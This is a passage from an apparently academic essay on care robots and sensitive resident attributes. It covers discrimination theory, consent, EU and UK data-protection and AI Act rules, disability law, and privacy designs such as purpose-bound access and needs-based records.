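Ignoring an attribute can also insult people. *The Indignities of Color Blindness* argues that ignoring an applicant's race while considering other parts of her background treats racial identity as inferior and stops her from expressing herself fully. Withholding all knowledge of residents' religion from a care-home robot could do the same. If a filter removed every reference to religion, the robot would ask one resident about his choir and remember the answer, but change the subject whenever another mentioned her mosque. Even if the robot avoided everyone's religion equally, the rule would affect an atheist little but keep a devout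 resident from talking with the robot about much of her life.

### Services built for a supposed normal user

Disability scholars object to ignorance of disability because a service that takes no account of it is seldom neutral. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson coined the word "normate" for the imagined standard person against whom others appear deficient. In a 2011 essay on "misfits", she argues that the problem lies in the relation between a body and its surroundings. A wheelchair user fits a building with ramps and misfits one with stairs, though his body is the same in both. Aimi Hamraie's *Building Access* (2017) traces how architects and engineers based their designs on such a standard body.

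Social attitudes matter as well as buildings. Heather Love, in *Stigma*, counts disapproval of people who seem different among the factors that turn an impairment into a disability. On this view, the slow speaker's difficulty comes partly from engineers who gave the robot a three-second limit because it suited the users they had in mind. Withholding information about his stroke from the robot does not correct their assumption about who would use it.

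The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who is disabled, thinks such arguments can be too optimistic. Impairments can cause pain or fatigue that no redesign removes. Some needs also conflict, so no single design will suit everyone. A partially sighted person may want large white letters on a black background, while a dyslexic person may prefer black letters on yellow paper. The home would therefore need more than one menu and some record of who wants which, but the record can contain "white on black" without a diagnosis.

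### A larger-print menu and a pitying face

A robot that brings a man with poor sight a larger-print menu treats him differently because of his disability. So does a robot that shows him a pitying face, a response GPT-3.5 selected for blind people. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman offers a way to distinguish the two cases in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that treating people differently because of a trait is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth.

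Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it expresses in its society, given that society's history, and on whether the person acting has enough power or status to put the other down. A head teacher can seat pupils on two sides of a hall by surname without demeaning anyone, but separating Black and white pupils this way would be demeaning. An act can demean someone even if it was well meant and nobody felt hurt. Lenhardt (2004), in *Understanding the Mark*, likewise proposes that American courts consider whether an act conveys a message of racial inferiority, not only whether the discrimination was intentional.

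Giving the man a large-print menu treats him as someone who will read it and choose his own dinner. The robot's sad face presents him as someone to feel sorry for. He may not be able to see the face, but other diners can, and on Hellman's test it could demean him even if nobody told him about it. The power condition is also met, because he relies on the home for food and care. Giving him the large-print menu could also be part of demeaning treatment if the robot announced across the dining room that he can't see, or asked his daughter what he would like.

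People may disagree about what an act expresses, as the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed did about cautious advice. Hellman accepts that the test requires interpretation, but thinks some interpretations are better than others and that people can argue about them. A manufacturer that sells one robot in many countries would have to interpret the robot's behavior separately in each, because the same gesture may be polite in one place and condescending in another.

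The test is also poorly suited to treatment that nobody notices. If the robot always answered Muslim residents' calls last and no one spotted the pattern, it would be hard to say what that expressed, but the residents would still wait longer. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) distinguishes accounts that object to discrimination because it makes people worse off from those that object because it is disrespectful. It groups the usual fairness methods in machine learning with the harm-based accounts. A care home therefore needs to check for both harm and disrespect, since a robot could share its time equally among residents and still make pitying faces.

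### Whether a robot can disrespect anyone

One objection that Basu and Schroeder raise to their own view is that people may have no more control over their beliefs than a tornado has over its path, and a tornado that destroys one house and spares the rest of the street has not wronged the owner. Basu and Schroeder reject the comparison for people, but it is harder to dismiss for a robot.

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) argue that an AI system can have beliefs, or something like them, if it is disposed to reason and act as though something were true. A planner that speaks more simply to a resident because it rates him as probably confused would qualify. It is less clear whether such a state can wrong him. Ma and Valton discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four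 juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed armed robberies. One of the two authors finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, but the other does not, if nobody had acted on it or made it known.

A belief may need more than the right function to wrong someone. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2020) bases this kind of wrong on the part beliefs play in people's relationships. *How Can Beliefs Wrong* (2018) connects it to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's participant stance, the attitude of someone who is involved with another person and can trust or resent him, rather than merely manage him. The wife in the wine example has stopped trusting her husband, whereas a robot may never have been able to trust anyone in that sense. A lonely resident who talks to the robot every day may still care what it "thinks" of him, and his hurt would be real even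 if the robot had not wronged him.

The people who make and run the robot do have attitudes, and they have more control over its inferences than most people have over their own. A nurse can't help noticing a headscarf, but somebody decides whether to install software that classifies residents by religion and whether to store the result. If Enoch and Spectre are right that the wrong lies in conduct around a belief, we should look for it in these decisions. Hellman's test can apply directly to the robot's behaviour, because a pitying face has a public meaning whether or not the robot feels pity.

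Makers may answer that they never chose the face, which came from a general language model that another company had trained. They are less blameworthy than someone who programmed it on purpose, but that does not excuse putting an untested model in front of residents, especially after published tests have shown the problem. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* also argues that a model can be morally criticised for performing worse for disadvantaged groups, regardless of the effects. A speech recogniser that fails mostly for disabled residents would be open to that criticism even if nurses made up for every failure.

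Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that machines' lack of attitudes is a reason to keep some decisions away from them. When a decision will change someone's life, that person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if an AI would reach the same answer. Susienka has judges and doctors in mind, so the argument hardly applies to decisions about a lunch tray. It could apply to the decision to move a resident to a locked dementia unit. Giving the robot fuller information about her would not then meet the objection, which is that a person should make the decision.

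### What consent changes

Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a carer may undress a resident who agrees to it, but doing so without her agreement may be assault. Similarly, a resident who tells the robot her religion so that it can plan her meals has little ground to complain when it uses the information for that purpose. That does not mean she has agreed to every other use. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the manufacturer would need a separate justification for keeping the information.

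Some objections still apply when a person has consented. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* discusses transgender people who choose to run gender-recognition software on themselves to see whether they pass as their gender. They have agreed to the guess, but they still have to fit the program's standard of what a man or woman looks like. A blind resident could likewise say that he doesn't mind a pitying face, but he can't consent for the other blind people in the dining room.

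One resident's consent can also expose another. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum described this in 2014 as a "tyranny of the minority". If enough people reveal an attribute, software can learn which habits go with it and infer it for people who said nothing. A resident who keeps her religion private therefore relies partly on others doing the same, or on a rule that forbids the inference.

Consent also has to be free, and a person who can't dress or reach the toilet alone may not feel able to refuse. Eidelson notes that people whose options are too limited can be able to choose without having a life that is really their own. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a more specific test in his 1987 book *Coercion*, under which a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be.

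Suppose a care home offers robotic help with dressing only to residents who register their disabilities. If a carer still comes within ten minutes for anyone who refuses, the robot is an extra and the home has made an offer. But if the home has cut so many staff that residents who refuse wait an hour and a half, it is withholding care it already owes them, and the offer has become a threat. The consent form could be identical in both cases, so the home would have to compare the care of residents who agreed with that of residents who refused to find out which case it is in.

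Dependence alone does not make consent worthless. Patients often agree to surgery when every alternative is terrible, and surgeons rightly treat their agreement as valid. Dismissing a resident's decision because she needs help would also be disrespectful, since she is able to make it herself. The pressure she is under is a reason for the home to make refusal easy and let her change her mind later.

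Some residents with dementia can't understand the question or remember their answer. A relative can give permission for them, which is better than a guess by the robot, but it isn't the resident's own consent. The relative also may not know what the resident wants to keep private. A daughter who fills in the form may put down the family's religion without knowing that her mother gave it up years ago and never wanted the family to find out.

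## What the law forbids a robot to infer and requires it to accommodate

When a daughter writes her mother's religion on a care home's form, EU data protection law lets the home record it only if an exception applies. Yet a home in England must meet reasonable food requirements that arise from a resident's religion, and it can't do that without finding out what they are. The law likewise restricts recording a resident's disability while requiring the home to accommodate it. As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to a care robot, so working out what they mean for the three residents requires reasoning from rulings about other things.

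### Religion and health, but not gender

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. *What is in a name?*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists these categories in full. They include data revealing religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and data concerning health, which according to the GDPR's recitals includes disability. Gender and age are not on the list. Britain kept the same rules after leaving the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, although its health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to most nursing homes.

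Article 9 has ten exceptions. The most useful one lets a care home process the data it needs to provide health or social care, if national law or a contract with a health professional allows it and the people responsible owe a duty of secrecy. This exception does not depend on consent, which some residents can't give freely or at all. But it covers only care, so a manufacturer that wants to keep residents' conversations to improve its product would in practice need their explicit consent.

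An organisation that collects people's gender still has to show that it needs the information. In January 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the French rail company SNCF Connect did not need it to sell tickets. The company had made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought one. Some night trains had carriages reserved for women, but the Court held that this did not justify asking every customer, including those who travel by day. By the same reasoning, a care home could ask about gender where it matters for washing or dressing. The maker of a companion robot that requires users to give their gender at registration, as ElliQ does, would need a better reason in Europe than a friendlier form of address.

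### Facts that reveal other facts

Article 9 can also apply to proxies for sensitive traits. The leading ruling is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often infer a couple's sexual orientation by comparing the two names. The Court therefore held that publishing the names counted as processing special-category data.

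The Court refused to read Article 9 more narrowly for health and sex life than for religion. The article covers data "revealing" religion but data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" might suggest a more direct link. The Court rejected that distinction because it would undermine the protection the law is meant to give. It also rejected the commission's excuse that it had too few staff to check the declarations itself. A public care home could therefore hardly defend a robot that records everything by saying that nobody has time to ask the residents.

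The CJEU later went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying for somebody else.

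The instruction "no tray before sunset" is therefore probably special-category data if the robot stores it under a resident's name. So is a robot's wrong guess that a woman who lost her hair to chemotherapy is a Muslim. Recording residents' needs instead of labels still helps the home store no more than necessary, but it doesn't exempt the record from Article 9.

Taken literally, these rulings would also cover every picture of a resident in a headscarf or a wheelchair. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, was less strict in its 2020 guidelines on video. They treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as special-category data only if someone uses it to deduce a sensitive trait. But the guidelines predate the rulings and are hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the company's aim is irrelevant. Under the Meta ruling, if an organisation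 collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A robot that steers around a wheelchair and discards the image is probably legally safe, but a manufacturer that keeps complete recordings for fault analysis faces a much greater legal risk.

### The ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower rule with heavier penalties. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned systems that use biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour (such as the face, voice or gait), to infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, age or disability. Fines reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future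 of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban. They are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, but courts and companies have little other guidance. The table combines the guidelines with the high-risk category described below and Article 9 of the GDPR.

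| What the robot infers | Banned by the AI Act? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by GDPR Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion from a face or tattoo | Yes | – | Yes |
| Race from a voice | Yes | – | Yes |
| Religion from a headscarf | No | No | Yes |
| Disability from the way someone walks | No | Probably | Yes |
| Emotion from a face | Not in care | Yes | Only if it reveals health or another listed trait |
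| Gender from a face | No | Probably not | No |

The AI Act bans software that claims to detect religion from a face, which would rarely work. A care robot is most likely to guess religion from a headscarf, and the ban does not cover that guess because the Commission does not count clothes and accessories as biometric data. The GDPR still applies to the guess, so the care home would need an exception to store or use it.

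It is also unclear how the ban applies to a general vision-language model. The Commission limits the ban to systems whose objective is to infer one of the listed traits. It therefore probably doesn't cover a model that infers a resident's religion while planning lunch, but it probably would if the home instructed the same model to report each resident's religion from her face.

A separate ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The Commission gives care robots as an example of a use outside the ban, so a robot such as Navel may read residents' expressions. But the carers in the same room are at work, so the home must take precautions against the robot screening them too.

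Where the Act does not ban biometric categorisation by a sensitive trait, it classes it as "high-risk" and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat sorting people by health data as high-risk, but not sorting them by age or gender for advertising, according to the summary in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. That leaves some doubt about whether a robot would count as high-risk if it classified gender to decide who helps a resident wash. Software that recognises an unsteady walk might also fall outside the category, because the Act exempts features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

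### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It kept the ban on inferring religion and race but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For biometric categorisation, these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they begin on 2 August 2028.

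The delay may last longer for some robots. If a manufacturer puts one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes many robots, out of the AI Act's main safety regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Software that infers disability from gait is high-risk for a different reason, so it would probably stay under the AI Act.

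The change that matters most to a care home concerns tests for bias. Previously, only the providers of high-risk systems could use the AI Act's permission to process special-category data for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends it to the providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as the care home. The home may now compare how long the robot keeps residents of different religions waiting, if it meets strict conditions:

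- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job
- the home limits re-use, pseudonymises the data and controls who sees them
- no other party receives the data or gets access to them
- the home deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Under the first condition, the home may not use real residents' data to test whether changing "Christian" to "Muslim" alters a planner's choices, because it can test this with invented residents. The condition does allow real data for measuring actual waiting times, which invented residents cannot provide. Under the third condition, the home could not simply send the data to the manufacturer for analysis. Pseudonyms also give little protection in a home with only one Muslim resident, since everybody would know who she was.

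The National Law Review reported that Europe's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for such processing to remain "strictly necessary". The final text contains those words. Article 4a permits these tests but does not require them of anyone who was not already obliged to look for bias. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 similarly permits the use of data on religion, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment. This permission does not cover decisions about a particular person, and any resident can opt out in writing.

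### Duties to adjust

The EU's directives on discrimination in services cover only race and sex, so the duty to accommodate a disabled resident comes mainly from national law. Britain's law is unusually demanding. Under section 20 of the Equality Act 2010, a service provider must make reasonable adjustments if a practice, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. An employer has this duty only if it knows, or should know, that an employee is disabled. For services, Schedule 2 applies the duty to disabled people generally, so the provider must plan for their needs before a particular person arrives.

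The law requires more than bare access. In Roads v Central Trains (2004), decided under an earlier act, a wheelchair user could not cross between platforms at Thetford station. The train company suggested that he travel on to Ely and take a train back to the other platform. The Court of Appeal held that the company should have provided an accessible taxi, because the law aims to bring disabled people's access as close as is reasonable to everyone else's.

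The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses open to the public, including nursing homes, to make reasonable modifications for disabled people unless these would fundamentally alter the service. In 2001 the Supreme Court required the PGA Tour to let Casey Martin, a golfer with a circulatory disorder, ride in a cart, and held that organisers must examine each person's circumstances. Courts usually expect the person to ask for a modification, unless the need is obvious.

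American law also limits what a business may ask. Justice Department regulations forbid it to ask a wheelchair user about the nature and extent of the disability. A nursing home must ask its residents medical questions to care for them, but a robot at the front door should not ask a visitor such questions.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It does not cover religion. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule in the Federal Register that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include anything a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take any of these attributes as an input, and then to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.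 The rule does not forbid a tool merely for using such an input. Providers need not search for tools without such inputs, but the general ban still applies to them.

Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, although the American College of Radiology noted that enforcement had become uncertain because HHS was reorganised and guidance was removed from its website. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule insofar as they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the one on decision support tools, and HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the core protections remain in effect.

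### The care home, task by task

A care home in the EU can probably record a meal instruction such as "halal, no tray before sunset" under the GDPR's exception for social care. The kitchen does not need the word "Muslim" to follow it, so the GDPR's requirement to hold only necessary data counts against giving the robot that word. England's 2014 care regulations count reasonable requirements arising from a person's religious or cultural background as nutritional needs. American nursing homes in Medicare and Medicaid must make reasonable efforts to reflect residents' religious needs in their menus.

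If nobody tells the robot about the fast and it brings one unwanted tray at noon, that is unlikely to break any law. But if the home gives the resident no proper meal after sunset for a month, it might breach the English care regulations. This could also be indirect religious discrimination under the Equality Act if the home could not justify its timetable.

**Medicine.** A schedule that moves a tablet from noon to sunset contains health data and indirectly reveals religion. The doctor or pharmacist who approves it can pass it to the robot under the same exception for care. Under the American rule, a robot is probably a decision support tool if it uses age and sex to judge whether a missed dose is dangerous, but probably not if it only repeats the schedule, because a clinician has already made the decision. If the robot never receives the new schedule and prompts the patient to take the tablet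 at noon, any claim would more likely be for negligence than discrimination.

**Dressing.** The home may store whether the man who uses a wheelchair can stand and which of his sides is stronger, because nobody could dress him safely without knowing this. A British home would have to plan for wheelchair users before the robot started work. It could have a carer dress him instead, but probably not if he then had to wait an hour while the robot helped others immediately. The care record should also include the woman's requests to have only female carers and to have no images of her stored without her headscarf. The request for female carers is probably ordinary personal data unless the record links it to her religion, but the headscarf request probably falls under Article 9.

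**Conversation.** The three-second limit on requests is probably a "practice" that puts people with speech impairments at a substantial disadvantage. The robot can wait longer without its conversation software storing the slow speaker's diagnosis, so the home would struggle to show that storing it there was necessary. The software does not need to store the woman's religion either. If she wants the robot to remember what she tells it about her mosque, the safest legal basis is her explicit consent.

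### If the robot was never told

A robot cannot be sued, so responsibility falls on the people and companies that make or use it. Under the GDPR, the care home is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the manufacturer is a processor that follows the home's instructions. A manufacturer that uses recordings for its own purposes also becomes a controller. The GDPR exempts a family that uses a robot at home for purely personal purposes, but not the company that receives the data. For physical injuries, a new EU product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

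A care home may still be liable for discrimination if its robot doesn't know about a resident's disability. Section 15 of the Equality Act forbids treating someone unfavourably, without justification, because of something that arises from their disability, such as slow speech. A provider has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. But according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's 2011 code of practice, a provider usually can't plead ignorance of what its own employee knew. The nurse who wrote the care plan knew about the stroke, so the home would struggle to rely on the robot's ignorance. Not knowing about a disability is no defence for failing in the duty to make adjustments in services.

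Removing an attribute does not always rule out direct discrimination either. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the rule did not mention sex and the council meant well. If a robot always left calls from residents on a Ramadan meal schedule until last, a court might reason the same way. If the robot relied on a less exact proxy for religion, such as a name, the claim would more likely be for indirect discrimination, which the home could try to justify.

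A home may also be unable to change a setting, like the three-second limit, because the manufacturer has fixed it. The home still provides the service, so it would then have to give the slow speaker another way to make his requests, such as a carer who comes when he presses a button.

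## Limiting access without cutting it off

A care home can limit its robot's access to a resident's profile without withholding all of it. It can record needs instead of labels, release a fact only for a named task, let the resident control her own profile, remove identity words from requests, or use the robot only in settings where somebody has tested it. It can also combine these designs. Adding noise to an attribute is another option, but a poor one when the robot needs the true value.

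### Recording needs instead of labels

Staff or residents enter instructions such as "no pork", "no tray before sunset" or "wait 15 seconds for an answer", so the planner never receives the word "Muslim" or "stroke". Instructions are also easy to correct, since a resident who starts eating pork can change one line without anyone having to ask whether she is still a Muslim.

The main weakness is that a list of needs can reveal the label, because its entries can be combined like any other cues. Suppose again that 5 per cent of residents are Muslim. Suppose also that "no pork" is listed for 90 per cent of Muslim residents and 6 per cent of the others, and "no tray before sunset" for 40 per cent of Muslim residents and 0.2 per cent of the others. If the two entries are independent within each group, a resident with both has a more than 99 per cent chance of being Muslim.

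Assistants with long-term memory can make such connections themselves. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 cases in which a sensitive fact could be inferred only by combining several conversations. For example, a user gives the date of an appointment, later mentions a booking code, and then comes across a directory that links the code to a counselling programme. The assistant then had to do an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, such as writing a packing list.

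The researchers tried six memory systems with a small language model and instructed it not to reveal private facts unprompted. In 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the system, it still revealed the complete fact (the person, service, place and date) in at least two of three attempts. When the model was given the full conversations, the figure was 22.9 per cent. Removing the clues that connected the records could change whether the model revealed the fact, even though every sensitive detail was still visible.

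A care home could break the connections in a similar way. The kitchen packs the halal supper and labels it tray 14, and the robot receives only the instruction to take tray 14 to room 6 at 8.47 p.m. that evening. This is also safer than the instruction "no pork", which doesn't cover everything that makes food halal. *Say Something Else* (2026) recommends that designers approach privacy by asking how much information is enough for the purpose, not only which words to remove.

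Other people may still work out the label. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes software that leaves out a protected fact but passes on enough context for the recipient to deduce it, and notes that filters have trouble detecting this. If the robot tells a neighbour that someone's supper always comes just after sunset, the neighbour can probably guess that person's religion.

### Releasing a fact for one task

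Under purpose-bound access, the facts stay in a profile that the planner can't read. A separate program, the gate, checks a list and passes on only what the current task needs. If L is the list of permitted pairs of task and fact, then for task *t* the planner receives the ordinary description of the scene plus

every fact *a* for which (*t*, *a*) is in L.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to each piece of data and check both whenever a program tries to access it. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an assistant may use a postal address to arrange a delivery but should not include it in a request for product support.

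Designers have good reason to withhold irrelevant facts from the planner rather than rely on it to ignore them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models stored facts about a user, along with questions to which some of those facts were irrelevant. For the median model, irrelevant facts distorted the answers in 53 per cent of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so the everyday rate is probably lower.

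Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried two remedies on the same test. When they gave the models only facts that closely resembled the question, failures fell from 56.2 to 24.4 per cent, but the models failed to make full use of helpful facts in 71.3 per cent of cases, up from 23.3. Resemblance is a poor guide to relevance, since "help me with my shoes" has little in common with "no feeling in the left foot". Sorting the facts under headings such as "health" and "schedule", without hiding any, interfered less with the use of helpful facts but reduced failures by only 8.8 percentage points on average. A written list might do better than either remedy for tasks that somebody foresaw, although neither study tested one.

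No single party knows enough to write the list. The manufacturer knows what the robot can do, so it could propose the tasks. Nurses and therapists know what each task requires, so they could mark the facts that each one needs. The resident knows what she minds sharing, so she could strike out entries. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the CIMemories benchmark, which marks facts in this way for invented people. Each person has more than 100 attributes, and each attribute is labelled necessary or inappropriate for each task. With 100 attributes and 12 tasks, a home would face 1,200 decisions per resident, so most entries would have to default to "no".

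Some facts fall between necessary and inappropriate. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) grades facts by whether they always matter to a request, may matter, or don't matter. When someone orders food, the fact that they are vegetarian always matters and their taste for Sichuan cooking may matter. Neither matters when they check the weather. A gate could release the facts that always matter and have the robot ask about those that may.

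A resident's open-ended request, such as "Help me get ready for my daughter's visit," is harder to handle. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the relevant contexts and norms may be difficult to identify in advance when an AI agent turns one instruction into many actions. The robot could split the request into listed tasks, such as dressing and fetching tea, and the gate could release facts for one task at a time. If a step isn't on the list, the gate would release nothing, and the robot would ask the resident or call a carer.

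A strict list also blocks help that nobody expected. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that a nurse recommended four vaccinations to a traveller. ChatGPT suggested a fifth, based on laboratory results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. If a list had allowed ChatGPT to use only past vaccinations for travel advice, it could not have made that suggestion.

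The gate also has two possible loopholes. First, if the planner names its own task, it can obtain facts about dressing by calling any task "dressing", so separate software has to identify the task. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that recent defences against malicious instructions likewise enforce their rules outside the model. Second, facts stay in the planner's working text after the task ends unless the software clears them. Clearing everything would also remove harmless details, such as which cardigan the resident asked for.

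### A profile that the resident controls

The resident could hold the profile herself, perhaps on a tablet, where she can read it, change it or switch it off. The planner receives what she has entered, and the robot asks her before acting on anything else. This keeps a wrong guess from entering her record unnoticed. Wohn and colleagues apply five conditions for consent from earlier research to such systems: consent should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not a burden. The last two conflict. Asking the fasting woman every day of Ramadan whether she wants lunch makes her consent very specific, but asking once for the whole month would burden her less.

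A delete button also has to delete the information everywhere it is stored. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory software, includes questions before and after a deletion request to check whether the information is gone. Azeem and colleagues also expect some people to enter false information to avoid a robot's reaction or to stop it from telling others. A false entry about religion may do no harm, but one about whether someone can stand could lead to a fall.

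People with dementia may forget that they switched something on, or that the profile exists. Many can still answer a question about the present, such as "Would you like some tea now?" The robot can rely on these answers for everyday choices, while someone the resident trusts manages the rest. That person's access should be limited too. A daughter may need to change mealtimes, but not to read what her mother tells the robot about her faith. If the resident refuses help that her profile lists as wanted, the robot should stop and call a carer, because it can't reliably tell a change of mind from confusion.

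In a shared household, the robot has to match each profile to the right person. Face or voice recognition would do this, but it requires biometric data that the household may not want to give. A badge is less intrusive, though people can forget it or swap it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for home robots, forbids the robot to tell a resident's secret to the person it is being kept from, or to tell a delivery driver anything about the residents. Ordinary help can break such rules. For example, if the robot reminds a man aloud to take his Parkinson's tablets, every visitor in the room learns about his illness.

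### What assistant and robot makers promise

The large AI companies already offer profiles that users can edit. Their assistants mostly run on phones and computers, but their rules are the closest existing models for a robot's memory.

By default, Claude does not store information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), but users can choose to include these topics. Anthropic's example of what Claude will then remember is a gluten allergy, so the company treats a person's needs as sensitive, as well as labels such as religion. If a robot had a similar default, the woman would have to change a setting before it could remember that she was fasting.

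A notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the journalist David Gewirtz doubts repeated warnings will reassure someone looking for help. They could be worse for a resident with dementia who has forgotten the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that switching the setting off removes the sensitive items already saved. But deleting a conversation does not delete memories that came from it.

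OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*. But its *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. The summary that users can inspect may leave things out, so a resident who relied on it could not be sure what the system held about her. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user must delete it, the original chat and any other copies, and OpenAI may still keep a log for up to 30 days.

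Google's Gemini can draw on a user's email and photographs if the user connects them. Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that it is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss such data if asked. Woodward admits that it can misread evidence. For example, it might conclude from hundreds of photographs at a golf course that a father loves golf, when he only goes there because of his son. A care robot could similarly infer that a resident is religious from her weekly visits to a chapel, when she goes for the company.

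Anthropic's default limits what the assistant stores, while Google's aim is about what the assistant infers. Neither stops a model from reacting to a religion someone mentions in the current conversation.

The home-robot company 1X has published less about sensitive facts, and its *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers contact details, payments and website activity, but not what its NEO robot sees, infers or remembers in a home. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can set rooms that the robot may not enter under remote control and hours when remote operators may take over. During those hours, according to Sandoval's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026), an operator can see whatever the robot does in the house, and 1X records the session to train the robot. These controls limit who can watch and when, but not what the software may infer about the people it films.

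### What older and disabled people want a robot to know

In 2009 Beach and colleagues published a survey of 1,518 American adults about technology that helps people live independently. Respondents with a disability were more willing than others to have their information recorded and shared. Respondents overall objected most to sharing information about using the toilet, to video recording, and to sharing with insurers or the government. In 2018 Hamidi and colleagues interviewed older adults who had difficulty pointing with a mouse, and asked them about software that monitors and adapts to their abilities. The interviewees liked the idea but had strong preferences about who should have the data and for what purpose.

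Studies of robots and visual AI had similar findings, though they didn't focus on older or disabled people. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports 19 interviews with American users of smart-home devices and chatbots, whose concerns about home robots varied widely depending on what the robot was doing. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about their videos. The interviewees were more willing to disclose information if it had a clear use and they kept control of it.

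A list that varies by task and recipient fits these preferences better than a single switch for all sensitive information. The evidence is stronger for health and daily activities than for religion or gender, and few of the people studied depend on others for care, so a home should ask its own residents before adopting a standard list.

### Removing identity words from requests

A person can reveal an attribute to the planner by mentioning it in passing. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to take the order of "the Chinese customer". They recommend filtering such words out of requests when they are irrelevant, because the words can lead the robot to act on a model's bias.

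In the care home, a carer might say, "Take this tea to the Muslim lady by the window." The filter would change this to "Take this tea to seat 4" and pass only that version to the planner. If two women are sitting by the window, the filter needs a record of which one is Muslim, or the robot has to ask the carer. The filter therefore withholds the attribute from the planner, but not necessarily from the whole robot.

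The filter must also recognise when an identity word matters. If a robot is told to "ask the blind man whether he can read the menu", knowing that he is blind could help it offer to read the menu aloud. A language model could first judge whether the word is relevant, but this judgement was often wrong in tests of the two-step method. Asking the speaker would be safer, though tiresome if the robot did it at every request.

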